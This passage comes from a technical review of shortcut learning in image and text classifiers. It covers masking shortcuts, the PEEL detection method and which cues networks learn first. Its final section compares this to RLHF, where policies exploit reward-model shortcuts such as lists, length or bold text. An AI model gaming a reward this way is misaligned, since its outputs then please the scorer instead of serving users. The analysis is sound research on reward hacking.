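Covering the watermark makes the classifier wrong whenever the background is misleading. The classifier gives the background the same weight as before, but it can no longer use the watermark, which pointed to the right answer in these cases. In general, covering a shortcut that agrees with the label makes the classifier start failing on a group exactly when the group's margin was above zero but no greater than that shortcut's salience.

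Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst-performing group never falls as coverage increases. If the core feature's salience exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, the classifier labels every group correctly. In the example, covering the background alone is enough to achieve this, so developers who can cover only some shortcuts should start with the most salient.

The UrbanCars results fit this account. Under ordinary training, accuracy on images with a misleading background was 82% when the object helped and 29% when the object was also misleading. A classifier that ignored the object but used the background as before should score between these two figures. The four methods with object labels scored between 33% and 78%, and those with background labels also scored within the corresponding range. Accuracy when both shortcuts were misleading also rose in all eight cases.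 The larger losses in the table therefore don't establish that the classifiers came to rely more on the remaining shortcut.

Classifiers may still shift their reliance between shortcuts in other settings. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on images whose backgrounds predicted the label, and found that adding predictive watermarks improved performance on images with misleading cues. They infer that the watermarks had reduced reliance on the background, which suggests that removing the watermarks could increase that reliance again. Alavi's independence assumption rules out most such shifts. If two shortcuts tend to occur together, a classifier that loses one can give more weight to the other, as a regression does when it omits a correlated variable.

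In text, *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023) found that three debiasing strategies could increase a model's reliance on hidden biases. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ten language models, where reducing one social bias, such as gender bias, often worsened another.

### Tests of the coverage theory

Alavi planted four shortcuts, including a coloured tint and a border, in photographs of cats and dogs. A network trained on every possible combination of covered shortcuts. When coverage significantly changed a group's accuracy, the change was in the predicted direction 97.6% of the time. Accuracy in the worst group rose from zero with no shortcuts covered to 70.9% with all four covered.

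One prediction was that increasing coverage would not change accuracy for groups whose misleading shortcuts were already covered, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The core feature alone supports only about 73% accuracy on these images, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting some of its errors.

One set of bird photographs contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Covering the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, covering the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%.

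Faulty edits can undo these gains. Some edits damage the core feature, for example by replacing the bird with one of the other class while keeping the old label. If p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, the theory says that the share of such edits must stay below

[p − σ(total salience of uncovered shortcuts)] / (2p − 1)

In the invented example, the limit on faulty edits is 12.5% with only the background covered and 50% with both covered. For the bird photographs with only the background covered, Alavi predicted a limit of 10%, but a 5% rate of faulty edits already cut accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. After seeing this failure, Alavi revised the calculation to allow for unequal class sizes and got a limit of 3%.

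Alavi's procedure, PEEL, finds shortcuts by randomising each candidate and measuring how much the classifier's output score changes. Counting changed predictions instead can miss shortcuts that support the same prediction. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog photographs, randomising any one of them rarely changed a prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas PEEL found all eight.

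On UrbanCars, PEEL raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1% using exact replacements for backgrounds and objects. A version that discovered the shortcuts and generated the edits automatically reached only 72.0%, largely because many of its edits failed to change the shortcut.

### Which shortcut a network learns first

An easily learned shortcut is a classifier's closest equivalent to a feature that a policy can shift a long way per unit of KL distance.

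*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared cues that predicted the label equally well. Colour, scale, shape and orientation each identified the correct class perfectly in the training images of simple shapes. Test images in which the cues conflicted then revealed which cue a network had learned.

Three types of network all strongly preferred colour. One of them, ResNet20, also picked up scale, shape and orientation to a lesser extent, in that order. Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the labels from that cue alone. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. ResNet20 therefore preferred the cues in order of how easy they were to learn, although four cues are a small sample.

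They also trained new networks on data in which colour no longer predicted the label. These networks preferred scale, and the order of the remaining cues did not change. In photographs of faces, networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, and when ethnicity was removed, they preferred gender. These results support the prediction that networks move to the next-ranked feature, if features are ranked by how easy they are to learn. They can't support a ranking by correlation, because every cue was equally correlated with the label.

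Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, ran a similar comparison on reading comprehension. In some tasks, a model had to find the answer in a passage, and three shortcuts worked on every training question:

- choosing from the first sentence
- choosing from the sentence most similar to the question
- choosing the only name or other entity of the right type

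In multiple-choice tasks, the model could instead pick an option containing a word that often appeared in correct options, or the option that shared the most words with the passage and question.

They measured ease by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers using a model that learns as it goes. The faster the model learns to predict the answers, the fewer bits are needed. The table gives the results in thousands of bits for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Figures are comparable only within a dataset.

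| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Similar sentence | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Entity type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Similar sentence | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Entity type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Particular word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Shared words | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Particular word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
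| | Shared words | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Both models ended up preferring the first-sentence shortcut on the first two datasets and the particular-word shortcut on the other two. In seven of eight cases, the preferred shortcut was the one with the shortest description length. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, where the similar-sentence shortcut was easier by this measure.

Description length did not predict which shortcut the models learned first in the multiple-choice tasks. They relied more on shared words early in training and more on the particular word later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the models could already recognise shared words before training but needed hundreds of steps to learn which word marked correct options.

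These measures of ease are also close to the preferences they are meant to predict, because both studies measured ease by training networks on a single cue, then measured preference by training similar networks on several cues. The agreement between the two helps forecast which cue a network will prefer, but it doesn't explain why a cue is easy.

Networks can favour a less accurate shortcut if it is easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave networks one feature that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times larger. The networks relied on the less accurate feature much more than an optimal classifier would. For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derive a rule that favours the feature with the larger product of signal size and predictive strength. Lyu and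 colleagues' exposure score for exploits similarly multiplies frequency by acceptance rate.

### From classifiers to policies

The closest counterpart to these classifiers in RLHF is the reward model, which is also trained to predict labels on a fixed dataset. Removing a shortcut and retraining the classifier is therefore like balancing preference data by length and training a new reward model, not like subtracting a length penalty from an existing model's reward.

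Unlike a classifier, which cannot change its test images, a policy produces the responses on which it is scored, so a policy that earns reward for lists can write more of them. A classifier that relies on backgrounds makes errors on images where the background is misleading, even if its use of that shortcut has not changed. Bias substitution, however, requires the policy's responses to change.

Also, a feature that is easy for a reward model to learn isn't necessarily easy for a policy to produce. For example, Zhang and colleagues' reward model easily learned to favour bold text, but offline DPO added little bold text because the starting model rarely used it.
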